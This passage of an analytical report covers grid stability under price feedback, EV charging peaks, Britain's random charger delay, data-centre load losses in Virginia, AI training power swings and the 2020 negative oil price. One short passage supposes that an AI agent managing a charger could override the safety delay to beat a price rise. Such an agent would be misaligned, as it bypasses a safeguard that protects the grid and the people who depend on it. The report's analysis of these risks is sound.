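Devices that share a clock act together at fixed times, while devices that respond to the same price can act together whenever it changes, and their response then changes the price again. This feedback, along with a two-minute delay, made the simulated Belgian batteries overshoot.

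Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, worked out when this process settles down. In their basic model, the grid operator doesn't know how customers will react to a price, so it assumes they will use as much electricity in the next interval as in the last one. It sets the price at the cost of producing the final unit of that amount. Customers adjust their use in response, and the operator sets the next price from the new level of demand.

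Suppose the price starts €10 above the level at which supply and demand match. Customers cut back, so the operator expects low demand and sets the next price too low. Customers then use too much, and the price after that is too high again. If supply and demand both follow straight lines, each deviation is a fixed multiple of the last:

x(next) = −(b / c) × x(now)

Here x is the price's distance from the balanced level. For each €1 rise in the price, demand falls by b and producers supply c more. The minus sign makes the price alternate between too high and too low.

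If b/c is 0.8, the deviations are €10, −€8, €6.40, −€5.12 and so on, shrinking to about €1 after ten rounds. If b/c is 1.2, they are €10, −€12, €14.40, −€17.28 and so on, growing to about €62 after ten rounds. Ten rounds take 50 minutes when a new price is set every five minutes, as in most American regional markets. In practice, the swings would stop growing once every flexible device was switching fully on and off, but by then they would be causing large changes in demand.

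The general condition uses elasticity, the percentage by which supply or demand changes when the price changes by 1%. The market is stable if demand is less elastic than supply at every price, by some minimum margin. At the balanced price, the ratio of demand elasticity to supply elasticity equals b/c. Some markets are stable without meeting this condition. In one example, the price still settled with a ratio of up to 2, because part of the demand never responded to the price.

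A stable market can still be very volatile. Roozbehani and colleagues show that the upper limit on its volatility is proportional to 1/(1 − θ), where θ is the largest ratio of the two elasticities. The limit is five times as high at θ = 0.9 as at θ = 0.5. Forecasting demand from several past intervals instead of one did not help much. In their simulations, once θ exceeded about 1.05, the market no longer settled from every starting point, even with such forecasts.

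The model assumes that power lines never overload and that the operator always has enough reserves, so it can't show whether unstable prices would cause a blackout. It also suggests that a few price-responsive customers do little harm, because most demand stays the same whatever the price. The risk grows as more customers let software control their heating, batteries and car charging in response to every price change.

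The instability arises because the operator learns how customers react to a price only after setting it. If electricity retailers predicted those reactions and bid the amounts they would buy at each price, the auction could immediately set a price that balances supply and demand. The argument over electric cars depends largely on whether retailers can do this.

### Car chargers in the cheapest hour

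An electric car is usually parked all night but needs only an hour or so of charging, so its owner can choose when to charge it. Time-of-use tariffs offer a lower price during fixed hours, usually at night. Other tariffs follow the wholesale price from hour to hour. Either way, charging software can look for the cheapest time, and every program on the same tariff will find the same one.

A low night-time price can therefore create a new peak. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) reviews six studies based on field trials or meter data, five of which found such a peak. In Alberta, Bailey and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 202 electric car owners in the second half of 2023. They paid some owners 3.5 cents for each kilowatt-hour they charged at home off-peak, mainly from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. The researchers grouped the cars on paper into sets of ten, as if each set shared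 a transformer. The sets exceeded their transformers' capacity more than twice as often as before. Managed charging, in which owners let someone else decide when the car charges, halved the number of overloads.

Brylle and colleagues found the same problem in Danish meter data. In their sample, 76% of overloads occurred at night, when electricity was cheap and other demand was low. Load reached up to 50% above a transformer's rated capacity. Home batteries can also cause night-time peaks. *The overlooked price feedback* (Hirth, 2026), a separate review, includes a British trial of 708 batteries in low-income homes. Their imports from the grid peaked at 2 a.m., when the cheapest period began, and this peak was about 40% higher than the evening peak before the batteries were installed.

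The exception among the six car-charging studies was a trial at public charging stations in Utrecht. There, the network charge depended on the load on the local transformer, and the organisers limited how much charging could take place at the low rates. The transformers were congested 1.3% of the time, compared with 1.6% when cars charged without control.

Simulations usually predict much larger peaks as more people buy electric cars, but Hirth argues that most exaggerate. Of the 38 simulations Hirth reviewed, 34 assumed that the number of cars charging would not affect the price. That is reasonable for one car but not for millions, because their extra demand raises prices in the cheapest hours.

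To test how much this matters, he simulated 100 German households connected to one transformer, using data from 2025. Half of them had a car that charged when power was cheap and could sell power back when it was expensive. He assumed that the country had 190,000 identical neighbourhoods, and so 9.5 million such cars. When charging did not affect prices, the neighbourhood's peak demand rose by 260%, after allowing for the additional electricity the cars used. When prices responded to the charging, the peak rose by only 5%, or by about a quarter without that allowance. The cars raised the price of the cheapest hours until several hours cost about the same, so they could charge more slowly over a longer period.

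However, the national price does not reflect the load on each local transformer. When only a quarter of the neighbourhoods had these cars, the peak in those neighbourhoods rose by 78%, because the fleet was too small to affect the national price. Other models that include the price response also find a weaker effect than Hirth's main result. Lilienkamp and colleagues simulated 15 million cars in Germany and found that charging still added as much as 40 gigawatts of demand in some hours, and that the peak was 75% higher with fixed prices.

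Hirth's result also depends on retailers correctly predicting what their customers' cars will do. He acknowledges that they apparently don't do this yet, though his evidence is only anecdotal. Hirth runs a consultancy that advises electricity companies, but he says no client commissioned the study or saw its results before publication.

In the paper on home batteries, Hirth explains how the prediction could fail. Once power costs the same in several hours, charging a battery in any of them costs the same. If one hour then becomes slightly cheaper, a fleet of identical batteries will all switch to it. Retailers who expect that switch will buy more power for that hour and make it the most expensive, so the batteries will switch away again. Charging can then flip back and forth between hours without settling. This is an extreme version of the −b/c example, in which a tiny change in price causes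 a huge change in demand.

Differences between owners make it less likely that devices will all act at the same moment. Cars come home at different times and need different amounts of electricity, and people differ in how much battery wear they will accept for a small saving. If most owners use the same charging software with the same settings, some of that variety disappears. A retailer that controls the batteries directly can avoid the problem by assigning them to different hours.

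The peaks in these studies are mainly a local problem. Transformers can withstand short overloads, and a failed neighbourhood transformer cuts off only a street or two. The chargers would threaten the whole grid only if they started so close together in time that the reserves could not keep up.

### Britain's random delay

If one million 7-kilowatt chargers started in the same second, they would add 7 gigawatts of demand, which would affect frequency in the same way as losing 7 gigawatts of generation. Britain's grid operator plans for a sudden loss of up to about 1.8 gigawatts, and operators in continental Europe together plan for 3 gigawatts. In the example grid with 150 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy, the frequency would fall by about 1.2 Hz per second and reach 49 Hz in less than a second.

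If the same chargers start at random moments over 600 seconds, they add about 12 megawatts per second (7,000 / 600). Demand then takes more than two and a half minutes to rise by 1.8 gigawatts. The fastest reserves can easily follow this increase while power stations raise their output. But after ten minutes, the chargers still need 7 gigawatts, and someone must have arranged to generate it.

Britain requires a delay of this kind under *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*. Before starting or changing its power, a charger must wait a random time of up to 600 seconds, chosen to the nearest second. It must also be capable of waiting up to 1,800 seconds, which would reduce the increase in the example to about 4 megawatts per second. The maximum delay must be adjustable over a communications network in case 600 seconds proves too short.

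The owner can cancel the delay, for example to charge immediately before a trip. The delay also doesn't apply if another system has already added an equivalent one, or if the charger is adjusting its demand as a service to the grid, since waiting could defeat the purpose. According to the British government's guidance for sellers, *Regulations*, the law covers private chargers for homes and workplaces that businesses have sold in Great Britain since 30 June 2022. It does not cover rapid chargers or chargers intended for public use.

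The same law makes the random delay more necessary. New chargers must come with preset charging hours outside peak periods, which the regulations define as 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. on weekdays. Owners can change the preset hours. If many manufacturers chose 10 p.m. as the start time, cars on that setting would all begin charging at once without the delay.

Protecting a neighbourhood transformer requires spreading start times over more than ten minutes. With a ten-minute spread, a car that needs an hour of charging will still be charging when the last of its neighbours starts, so the peak is almost as high as before. Hirth reviews a simulation of a South Australian suburb by Wu and colleagues, in which 34 of 56 transformers overloaded if every household had an electric car and began charging when the cheap rate started. Giving households different starting times for the cheap rate avoided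 the overloads.

The delay is a good safeguard against accidental synchronisation because it works inside each charger and needs no forecast or central controller. It works whether a simple timer or an AI agent gives the instruction to charge, provided that the agent cannot cancel the delay. But an owner who lets an agent manage the charger might also let it override the delay, and an agent trying to finish charging before the price rises would have a reason to do so. Remote adjustment is another weakness, since a faulty update could shorten the delay on many chargers at once.

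### Hijacked appliances

Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) argued in *BlackIoT* that an attacker who took over enough internet-connected appliances that use a lot of power, such as air conditioners and water heaters, could disrupt a power grid by switching them on together. The attacker would not need to break into a power station or the grid operator's computers. Princeton Alumni Weekly reported that the surge in demand could overload the grid and might lead to rolling blackouts, in which operators cut off one area after another.

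Other researchers replied in 2019 that the grid's existing protections would contain most such attacks. Relays that cut off customers when the grid's frequency falls too low would act even if nobody had recognised the attack or found the hijacked appliances. Many people would lose power for a time, but the grid would keep running, and operators could reconnect those customers much faster than they could restart the grid after a complete blackout.

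The two positions overlap, because Soltan and colleagues' central point, that customers' appliances can affect the grid without any break-in at a utility, holds even if relays stop the disturbance from spreading. The damage would depend on how many appliances the attacker controls and what else is going wrong at the time. A surge during a large hourly frequency swing, or when few heavy machines are running, would leave the grid a smaller safety margin. Random delays offer little protection, since an attacker who controls a device's software can probably switch them off.

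As with Australia's shared bidding software, a bad update could have the same effect without an attacker. But cutting off customers helps only when demand is too high. If many large users disconnect at once, as data centres in Virginia did in 2024, the grid suddenly has too much power, and operators have to reduce generation instead.

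## Data centres as a load: the loss of 1,500 megawatts in Virginia in July 2024

AI agents run in data centres, some of which use as much electricity as a city. Data centres this large can disturb the grid even if no agent controls any physical equipment. On 10 July 2024, data centres in Virginia suddenly stopped drawing about 1,500 megawatts from the grid, more than the output of a large nuclear reactor, because their protective equipment had switched them to backup power.

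### Six voltage dips in 82 seconds

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, investigated the event. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025, gives the location only as the Eastern Interconnection, the grid covering most of eastern North America. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and several other states, places the event in the zone of the utility Dominion.

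At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrester, which protects a line from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line and caused a short circuit. Circuit breakers disconnected the line within a fraction of a second. Many short circuits are temporary, such as when a branch touches the wire, so automatic controls reconnect the line after a pause. The controls at each end tried three times, first together and then at staggered times. Because the fault was permanent, these attempts caused five more short circuits.

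Local voltage dipped six times, each time to between 25% and 40% of normal for 42 to 66 milliseconds. The later dips came 0.5, 16, 21, 76 and 82 seconds after the first.

Data centres protect their servers from such dips with uninterruptible power supplies. These switch to battery power at once and usually return the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some sites also had a control that counted the dips. After three within a minute, the typical setting, it moved the site to backup power until someone manually reconnected it. NERC (2025) calls this "3 strikes you're out". At the third dip, about 1,260 megawatts of load left the grid and did not return for hours.

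The rule makes sense for a single site, because its batteries last only a short time and an owner whose supply keeps failing has good reason to start the generators early. But the same dips reached all the sites at once, so sites with the same setting reached the limit and disconnected together. Different settings would have broken up the loss. The timings show that no 60-second period contained more than four dips, so a control set to five in a minute would never have disconnected its site.

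NERC attributes most of the loss to how this counting interacted with the line's automatic reconnection. Both worked as intended, so this was the kind of accident that made Perrow wary of added safeguards.

### Why losing demand is dangerous

A sudden loss of demand pushes the frequency up. In the earlier example grid, losing 1.5 gigawatts of demand would raise it by 0.25 Hz per second. POWER Magazine points out that power stations already running at minimum output cannot reduce it. If too many stations shut down to avoid damage, the grid goes from having too much power to having too little.

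Voltage also rises. Current normally lowers the voltage along a line, and much of that drop disappears when the customers stop drawing power. High voltage can damage equipment or make more of it disconnect.

In July 2024, the frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and returned to 60 Hz in about four minutes. The deviation was smaller than the 0.075 Hz that European operators allow for predictable swings, partly because the eastern grid is large. Voltage reached 107% of normal, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, which keep voltage up when lines are heavily loaded. NERC concluded that neither rise had endangered the grid.

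Reconnection caused no trouble either, but 1,500 megawatts of demand returning at once would be as abrupt as losing a power station. NERC therefore recommended that grid operators agree with large customers in advance how quickly they may reconnect. If the same demand returned evenly over an hour, it would rise by 25 megawatts a minute.

### A larger loss in July 2026

Another 1,500 megawatts or so of load disconnected in the same zone in February 2025. A much larger loss followed on 22 July 2026, after a mechanical failure put a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia out of service. According to preliminary findings from PJM and Dominion, data centres first disconnected 2,970 megawatts of load. This raised the voltage, which made other data centres disconnect a further 1,099 megawatts. Total demand on PJM's grid fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, a net loss of about 3,800.

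The second wave makes this a small cascade, but it went no further. PJM's operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes; the standard allows 30. In August, PJM reported no significant effect on reliability, but in November, when it asked for new rules, PJM (2026) described such events as serious threats to the grid. The measurements support the August description, although the losses are growing. PJM already serves about 10 gigawatts of large computing sites and forecasts up to 30 more by 2030.

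PJM's account of the 2026 loss mentions only one fault, so counting voltage dips may not explain it. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, blamed data centres that tolerate too little variation in voltage. Planners have trouble predicting how much demand the next fault will remove. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand* reports that NERC examined 33,282 megawatts of operating data centres, and that grid models could not predict how 77% of that load would behave in a disturbance.

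### Power swings from AI training

Data centres can also disturb the grid while they stay connected, because their demand can swing widely from one second to the next when a site trains an AI model. In *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026), the Texas grid operator ERCOT describes them as using power at a consistent level around the clock, which may be true of hourly averages.

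Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, explain why power use swings during AI training. They worked at Microsoft, OpenAI and the chip maker NVIDIA, and used measurements from a real training run. Training a large model can occupy tens of thousands of processors, which work in lockstep. Each one calculates how the model should change to fit its share of the data. The processors then combine their results and update the model before starting the next round. Their power use is close to its maximum while they calculate and can fall close to idle levels while they exchange results.

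Because every processor waits for the others, their power demand rises and falls together across the whole site, about once a second in some training runs and once every few tens of seconds in others. The swings can reach tens of megawatts in one data centre. The researchers expect swings of hundreds of megawatts in the largest runs, which may span several data centres on the same grid.

Such fast swings barely change the grid's overall frequency. If demand swings 100 megawatts above and below its average once a second, the earlier formula for a regular oscillation gives a change of only about 0.003 Hz in the example grid's frequency. The one-minute battery tests change it more with far less power, because each swing lasts much longer.

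The greater danger is resonance. Parts of a power grid have natural rhythms, and small pushes in time with one of them can build into a large oscillation, just as gentle, well-timed pushes send a child higher on a swing. In a simple oscillator, pushes at the natural rhythm eventually produce a movement 1/(2ζ) times as large as a steady push of the same strength would. The damping ratio, ζ, measures how quickly the oscillation dies away. With a ratio of 0.05, the movement is ten times as large.

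The power swings measured in the paper were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second. Regions joined by long transmission lines can oscillate against each other at less than one cycle a second, and neighbouring generators can do so at about 1 to 2.5. The paper also warns of damage to turbine shafts, but it gives their natural frequencies as 7 cycles a second or more, well above the range of the strongest swings. The lines and groups of generators therefore seem more exposed than the shafts.

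In January 2019, a faulty generating unit at a power station in Florida caused a power swing of about 200 megawatts, and the oscillations stopped only when the unit went offline. They caused no serious disruption. Choukse and colleagues argue that a large training run could cause a larger swing. They also write that utilities have already documented the effects of synchronised computing, but the NERC work they cite dates from 2019, before training runs of this size. More recently, NERC has reported "significant oscillations" from large loads, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, though the article does not link any of them to a particular training run.

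Engineers can use software to smooth the demand, giving processors dummy calculations whenever their real work pauses. The researchers' version slowed training by less than 5%, but it wastes electricity, and a fault in the dummy calculations can crash the real work. Newer NVIDIA processors can smooth demand themselves by limiting how quickly their power changes and keeping it above a minimum. In a simulation based on the real training data, setting that minimum at 90% of rated power raised energy use by 10.5%.

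Batteries or similar storage in the server racks would avoid that waste by charging during the pauses and discharging during the calculations. However, covering the start and end of a whole training run would take a lot of expensive storage. The researchers recommend combining storage with smoothing in the processors. They also propose a monitoring system that slows the work when it detects a dangerous rhythm and, as a last resort, disconnects equipment. Disconnecting equipment would need care, since a sudden disconnection caused the trouble in Virginia.

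### New rules for large loads

The Virginia losses prompted rules that require data centres to "ride through" a disturbance, which means staying connected until it passes. Texas acted partly because ERCOT had recorded many similar losses since October 2022. The state's Public Utility Commission approved ERCOT's rule on 9 July 2026, and it took effect on 1 August.

The rule in ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) requires a large computing site to stay connected for at least 0.15 seconds when the voltage falls below 35% of normal, and for longer in milder dips. The site may reduce its demand during a deep dip but must return to at least 90% of its previous level within two seconds of the voltage recovering. It may not disconnect just because it has counted a certain number of dips. If its equipment cannot work without such a limit, it must tolerate at least six dips in 90 seconds. The six short dips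 in Virginia, which occurred within 82 seconds, would fall just inside that requirement.

The rule exempts sites that were already operating by 14 November 2025, and many that had signed and funded their connection agreements by then, unless they later make major changes. A site that breaks the rule must investigate and fix the cause, and ERCOT can disconnect it if it poses an imminent risk. One industry representative put the cost of compliance at $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*. ERCOT says modern equipment can meet the limits. Large power users dispute ERCOT's legal authority to regulate them.

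Nationally, NERC began with warnings. Its *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), an alert of the highest level, asked grid companies in May to collect data centres' protective settings, study the effect of losing the centres' load and install fault recorders. Companies had to report their progress but faced no penalty if they took none of these steps. On 16 July, six days before the largest loss, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of the year. PJM expected this first set to leave out ride-through limits, which would follow in 2027.

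The first standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). NERC and PJM then sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM wants ride-through rules from January 2027 for computing sites of 50 megawatts or more. The rules would also cover existing sites, which would have a year to comply. This is an important difference from Texas, because the data centres that disconnected in Virginia are already built.

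### Could AI agents cause such a swing?

In Virginia, the protective equipment reacted to the voltage, regardless of what the servers were computing. Neither NERC nor PJM attributes any of the losses to agents, and Choukse and colleagues studied only training. Agents mostly use inference, which means running a model after its training, and none of these groups reports a dangerous power swing from agents' use of it.

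Such a swing is physically possible. Requests from agents with different owners normally arrive at different times, which keeps total demand fairly smooth, but a shared failure could stop them all at once. Suppose the processors that serve agents in one region use 1,000 megawatts when busy and 400 when idle (the figures are invented). If a faulty login system blocks every request, demand falls within seconds by 600 megawatts, less than half of the 2024 loss. A surge would probably be smaller, because companies try to keep expensive processors busy, and extra requests have to wait once all the processors are in use.

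An emergency shutdown could have the same effect. A company that stopped a huge number of malfunctioning agents in one region would protect the grid better by letting the processors' power use fall gradually after their work ended. The limits NVIDIA built for training can do this whatever the reason for the stop. Grid planners need to know how quickly a site's demand can rise and fall to find out whether agents' activity matters there. NERC has asked them to collect those figures, and suggests that a site used for both training and inference may need separate data for each.

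## Commodity futures and physical supply: the negative oil price of April 2020

On 20 April 2020, the futures price of American crude oil for delivery in May fell to −$37.63 a barrel. Sellers were paying buyers to take the oil, for the first time since trading in these futures began in 1983. Price errors spread quickly in electricity markets because companies can store so little electricity. Oil can be stored for months, which normally gives producers and refiners time to wait out an unusual price, but in April 2020 traders ran short of storage.

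### How storage ties the futures price to the oil

A futures contract commits one party to sell and another to buy a fixed amount of a commodity on a set date, at a price they agree now. An oil producer might sell futures to lock in a price for next month's oil. A speculator who buys futures wants to resell them at a profit, not receive the oil, and so sells an identical contract before the first expires, which cancels it out. Anyone who still holds a contract after the last day of trading has to make or take delivery. For West Texas Intermediate (WTI), the main American grade, each contract on the New York Mercantile Exchange covers 1,000 barrels, delivered at Cushing, Oklahoma, where dozens of pipelines meet.

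The futures price depends on what it would cost to buy the commodity today and keep it until the delivery date:

F = S × exp((r + u − y) × T)

F is the futures price, S the spot price (the price for immediate delivery) and T the time until delivery in years. The annual interest rate is r, and u is the annual cost of storage as a share of the price. The convenience yield, y, is the value of having the commodity on hand, for example to a refinery that would otherwise have to shut down. The exponential function, exp, compounds these rates continuously.

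Suppose oil costs $20 today, interest is 2% a year, storage is 18%, and oil is so plentiful that the convenience yield is zero. Oil for delivery in six months should then cost 20 × exp(0.2 × 0.5), or $22.10. If the futures price is $26, a trader can borrow $20, buy a barrel, rent space in a tank and sell a futures contract. Six months later, the trader delivers the barrel for $26, pays $22.10 for the loan, interest and storage, and keeps $3.90. As more traders do this, their purchases raise the spot price and their sales lower the futures price until the profit disappears.

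In this trade, traders move real oil in response to a financial price. Fernandez-Perez, Fuertes and Miffre (2022) estimate in *The Negative Pricing of the May 2020 WTI Contract* that the trade became profitable in the first days of March 2020. They compared weekly changes in Cushing's stocks since 2004 with changes in the gap between the two nearest futures prices. When the gap widened by 52 cents, stocks normally grew by about 290,000 barrels a week. In March and April 2020, they grew by about 1.25 million, although that estimate rests on only seven weeks of data. Cushing's tanks were 47% full on 6 March and 76% full on 17 April, and customers had already booked most of the remaining space.

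Nobody can carry out the trade without an empty tank, so the two prices can diverge. The formula cannot produce a negative price, because an exponential is always positive, but the same reasoning with storage costs in dollars can. If keeping a barrel until June costs c, oil in May is worth F − c. On 20 April, the June contract settled at $20.43 and the May contract at −$37.63, which implies a cost of $58.06 for about a month's storage. *Black to Negative* (2020) attributes the negative price to the cost of storing one more barrel, which rises steeply when tanks are nearly full.

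### The last hours of the May contract

The May contract expired on 21 April. *Trading in NYMEX WTI Crude Oil Futures Contract* (2020), an interim staff report from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, found that traders still held 108,593 contracts when trading for 20 April began. That was about 69% more than usual at that stage. The contracts covered 108.6 million barrels, while all the tanks at Cushing could hold 75.8 million.

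The price started at $17.73, crossed zero at 2:08 p.m. New York time and reached −$39.55 twenty minutes later. The exchange bases the settlement price, the official price for the day, on trades between 2:28 and 2:30 p.m. In those two minutes, traders placed, changed or cancelled only 1,157 orders for the May contract, compared with 22,077 on the previous trading day and 47,554 a week earlier. The price was back above zero that evening, and the contract expired the next day at $10.01. Only 2,427 contracts went to delivery, slightly fewer than average, so very little of the trading at negative prices led to a physical transfer of oil.

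Zimbidis and Sircar (2026), in *Negative Oil & Nickel Squeeze*, modelled how far traders who cannot take delivery can push the price. They treat the market price as a weighted average of what oil would cost if everyone could take delivery and what these trapped traders have to accept. The weight on the second price is the trapped traders' net position as a share of all open contracts. Assuming oil would otherwise have cost $13.14, this share has to be 87% for the model to reproduce the price of −$37.63.

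The CFTC's position data suggest a much lower figure. At the start of the day, financial traders and traders too small to report their positions held 59,163 contracts to buy and 40,111 to sell. Even if none of them could handle oil, their net position would account for only 18% of the total. Either many commercial companies also lacked storage, or something besides trapped buyers drove the price down.

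### Index funds, trading programs and a group in London

Within a day, some commentators blamed index funds, which buy futures to let investors track the oil price. These funds regularly sell the expiring contract and buy a later one. The largest, the United States Oil Fund, held a huge position, but Fernandez-Perez and colleagues found that it had sold its last May contract by 13 April. They also found no evidence that changes in its holdings had predicted WTI prices or volatility since 2008.

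This largely clears the big index funds, but not every similar product. The Bank of China had sold retail customers an investment linked to the oil price and had bought WTI futures to cover it. Zimbidis and Sircar, drawing on earlier research, describe how the bank still had to sell those futures on 20 April. It used "trade at settlement" orders, in which two parties agree during the day to trade at that day's settlement price, plus or minus at most ten cents. By the afternoon there were too few buyers even at the maximum discount, and the remaining orders went into the ordinary market just as it was collapsing.

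A lawsuit against Vega Capital London, a small trading firm, centres on the same order type. Suppose a trader agrees in the morning to buy 100 contracts at that day's settlement price, then sells 100 in the ordinary market at an average of $5. If the settlement price is −$37.63, the trader earns $42.63 a barrel, or about $4.3 million, and ends the day holding no contracts. Each sale helps to push down the price at which the trader will buy.

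The plaintiff, a rare-coin dealer, bought ten contracts at $2.15 and sold them 34 minutes later at about −$7.10. It alleges that Vega's traders worked together to depress the price and made $633 million. Its expert calculated that from 2:08 to 2:30 p.m. the traders made more than 63% of aggressive sales, which are orders that execute immediately at the price on offer. One of the traders' messages that day read, "Just keep selling it every 5 points". These details come from a federal judge's order in the case, *Mish International Monetary Inc. v. Vega Capital London, Ltd* (Shah, 2025).

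The defendants answer that they expected the price to fall and traded accordingly. Their expert says they stopped before the final two minutes, when someone trying to manipulate the settlement price would have the most reason to sell. They also argue that the people who sold to them at settlement would otherwise have sold in the ordinary market and might have driven the price lower. In Bloomberg Law's *Traders who made 500 million in oil crash deny manipulation*, Vega blames a "once-in-a-century storm" caused by the pandemic. In June 2025, the judge let the coin dealer sue on behalf of other sellers, as MLex's *Plaintiff get class certification in US antitrust case over oil futures* (2025) reported. He did not decide whether anyone had manipulated the price.

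Trading programs were active. Between 9 a.m. and 2 p.m., the order book for the May contract changed about 11 times a second and the June book about 110 times, far too often for people entering orders by hand. But the CFTC staff did not separate automated from manual trades, so their figures cannot show whether programs deepened the fall. Programs that switch off when prices leave their expected range could explain why orders became scarce before settlement, but cautious human traders would have withdrawn too.

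The staff also declined to name a cause. Dan Berkovitz, one of the agency's commissioners, called the work "incomplete and inadequate" for that reason in his *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding the CFTC Staff Report* (2020).

If AI agents had made the same trades, investigators would have had less evidence. The case against Vega relies partly on chat messages. Programs that each found the profitable trade independently would leave only their orders, just as the Australian battery software left only its bids.

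### Did the price cut oil production?

More than a week before the oil price went negative on 20 April, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) and its partners agreed to the period's largest cut in oil production. They would reduce output by 9.7 million barrels a day from 1 May, which Fernandez-Perez and colleagues put at about 12% of world production. They were responding to the pandemic, not to the negative price. World consumption of oil and other liquid fuels fell by 18% between March and April as factories closed and people stopped travelling. The American oil price had already dropped from about $61 at the start of January to $18.27 on 17 April.

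American companies also shut wells that spring. The owner of a well that could produce for years had little reason to base that decision on a contract with one day left, especially when the June price was still above $20. But June oil then lost another third of its value, closing at $13.78 on 22 April. Prices alone are not enough to tell whether panic over the May contract contributed to that fall or traders simply realised that the tanks would still be full a month later.

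The negative price reached some producers through their sales contracts. Much American crude sells at a fixed difference from the WTI price, often averaged over a month. If a contract averages 21 daily prices, a $56 fall in one of them lowers the price of every barrel sold that month by about $2.70. This would hurt a company earning less than $20 a barrel, but the loss would end with the month.

Brent crude, the North Sea benchmark, faced the same worldwide glut as WTI, and its price fell steeply but stayed positive. Nagy and Merton (2020), in *Negative WTI Crude Futures Prices Event Study*, note that Brent futures offer settlement in cash, so holders can avoid taking delivery, and that the two contracts had traded close together until 20 April. Collapsing demand therefore explains both the low oil price and most of the production cuts. WTI fell below zero because its contract required physical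 delivery at Cushing, where storage space was short, but the negative price itself did little to physical supply.

### Nickel: an exchange cancels the trades

Two years later, a sharp rise in price disrupted the London nickel market. Nickel is used in stainless steel and batteries, and producers sell futures on the London Metal Exchange to protect themselves if its price falls. In theory, they are also safe if the price rises, because their metal gains as much as the futures lose. But the exchange accepts only refined "Class I" nickel, and many producers make cheaper grades. Zimbidis and Sircar explain that these companies could not deliver their own metal under the contracts. They had to buy the contracts back or keep paying as their losses grew.

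By late February 2022, nickel available in the exchange's warehouses had fallen to about 80,000 tonnes, from 173,000 the previous September. Russia's invasion of Ukraine then raised fears of a shortage. As the price climbed, producers and others who had sold futures bought them back, which pushed it higher. On 8 March, the price rose from about $50,000 a tonne at 1 a.m. to $101,365 shortly after 6 a.m. The exchange suspended trading at 8:15 and cancelled every trade made since midnight.

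The cancellation freed any company that had bought back its contracts that morning from a ruinous purchase, but it also left the company's original position open. Whoever had sold to it lost the profit. Some of these traders sued, and Britain's financial regulator opened an investigation. The suspension also hurt companies that use nickel, since they could not adjust their hedges on the exchange or see a current price there while it lasted. The New York exchange, by contrast, let the negative oil trades stand, so the losses were final but traders knew what they owed or were owed.

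### Did index funds raise food prices?

A rise in food prices can do more harm than one bad day for an oil producer, because poor families cannot postpone buying food. Grain prices rose steeply in 2007–08 and again in 2010–11, and riots broke out in several countries. The American fund manager Michael Masters told the US Senate in 2008 that index funds had caused much of the rise in commodity prices by putting large sums into futures. If he was right, purely financial trading had caused physical hardship.

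The agricultural economists Scott Irwin and Dwight Sanders disagreed. Index funds never take delivery, so their purchases remove no grain from the market. Irwin and Sanders tested whether changes in the funds' positions predicted later price changes and found little evidence that they did. Fernandez-Perez and colleagues used the same kind of test on the oil fund. The test can miss a price that responds immediately to a purchase or rises gradually over several months.

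Christopher Knittel and Robert Pindyck proposed looking at inventories instead. Suppose speculation holds the price of wheat 20% above the level that balances supply and demand, and each 1% rise makes consumers buy 0.1% less and farmers grow 0.1% more (the figures are invented). Each year then leaves a surplus of about 4% of the harvest, which someone has to store. If stocks don't rise, speculation is probably not holding up the price. Knittel and Pindyck applied this reasoning to oil and found that speculation had contributed little to the price surge that peaked in 2008.

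For food, low world grain stocks in 2007–08 support the same conclusion, since they fit poor harvests and growing demand for biofuel better than a speculative surplus. But the test is harder to apply to grain than to oil at Cushing. Farmers, households and governments hold stocks that official figures only estimate, so a surplus of 4% could easily go unnoticed. Governments can also turn a high price into a physical shortage. India and other countries restricted rice exports to protect their own consumers, which left less for countries that depend on imports. They would have had the same reason to do so if a faulty program had caused the price rise.

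### Safeguards and their side effects

Exchanges pause trading to slow sharp price moves. In New York, a move of 15% within an hour stops trading in a contract for two minutes. According to the CFTC, this happened to the May contract more than 30 times on 20 April. The pauses gave people time to notice a typing error or a faulty program, but they could not add storage space for oil. Trading in the much larger June market continued during the pauses.

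A price limit can also shift selling to another market. On 20 April, traders exchanged 11,568 contracts at the ten-cent limit on trade-at-settlement orders, about 70 times as many as in all of 2019. Sellers could not offer a bigger discount to attract more buyers, so some, including the Bank of China, had to turn to the ordinary market.

Margin is a deposit that covers a trader's possible losses. The exchange's clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers, demands more when the price moves against the trader. Someone who held one May contract from 17 to 20 April had to pay $55,900. These payments stop one trader's default from spreading to others, but they also force traders who run out of cash to close their positions, which moves the price further. Fernandez-Perez and colleagues list margin calls among the factors that worsened the oil crash, and rising margin requirements also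 contributed to the nickel squeeze.

Position limits cap the number of contracts that one trader may hold. The CFTC had issued a new rule on them a month before its staff report. Another commissioner, Rostin Behnam, wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Rostin Behnam Regarding Staff Report* (2020) that the events of 20 April raised serious questions about the agency's recent rules. A trader who sells in the ordinary market and buys the same amount at settlement ends the day with no position, so a cap on net holdings may not stop the practice alleged in the Vega case. Fernandez-Perez and colleagues suggest restricting speculators' ability to offset the two kinds of trade against each other in the delivery month. Strict limits also have a drawback, because producers need speculators to take the other side of their hedges.

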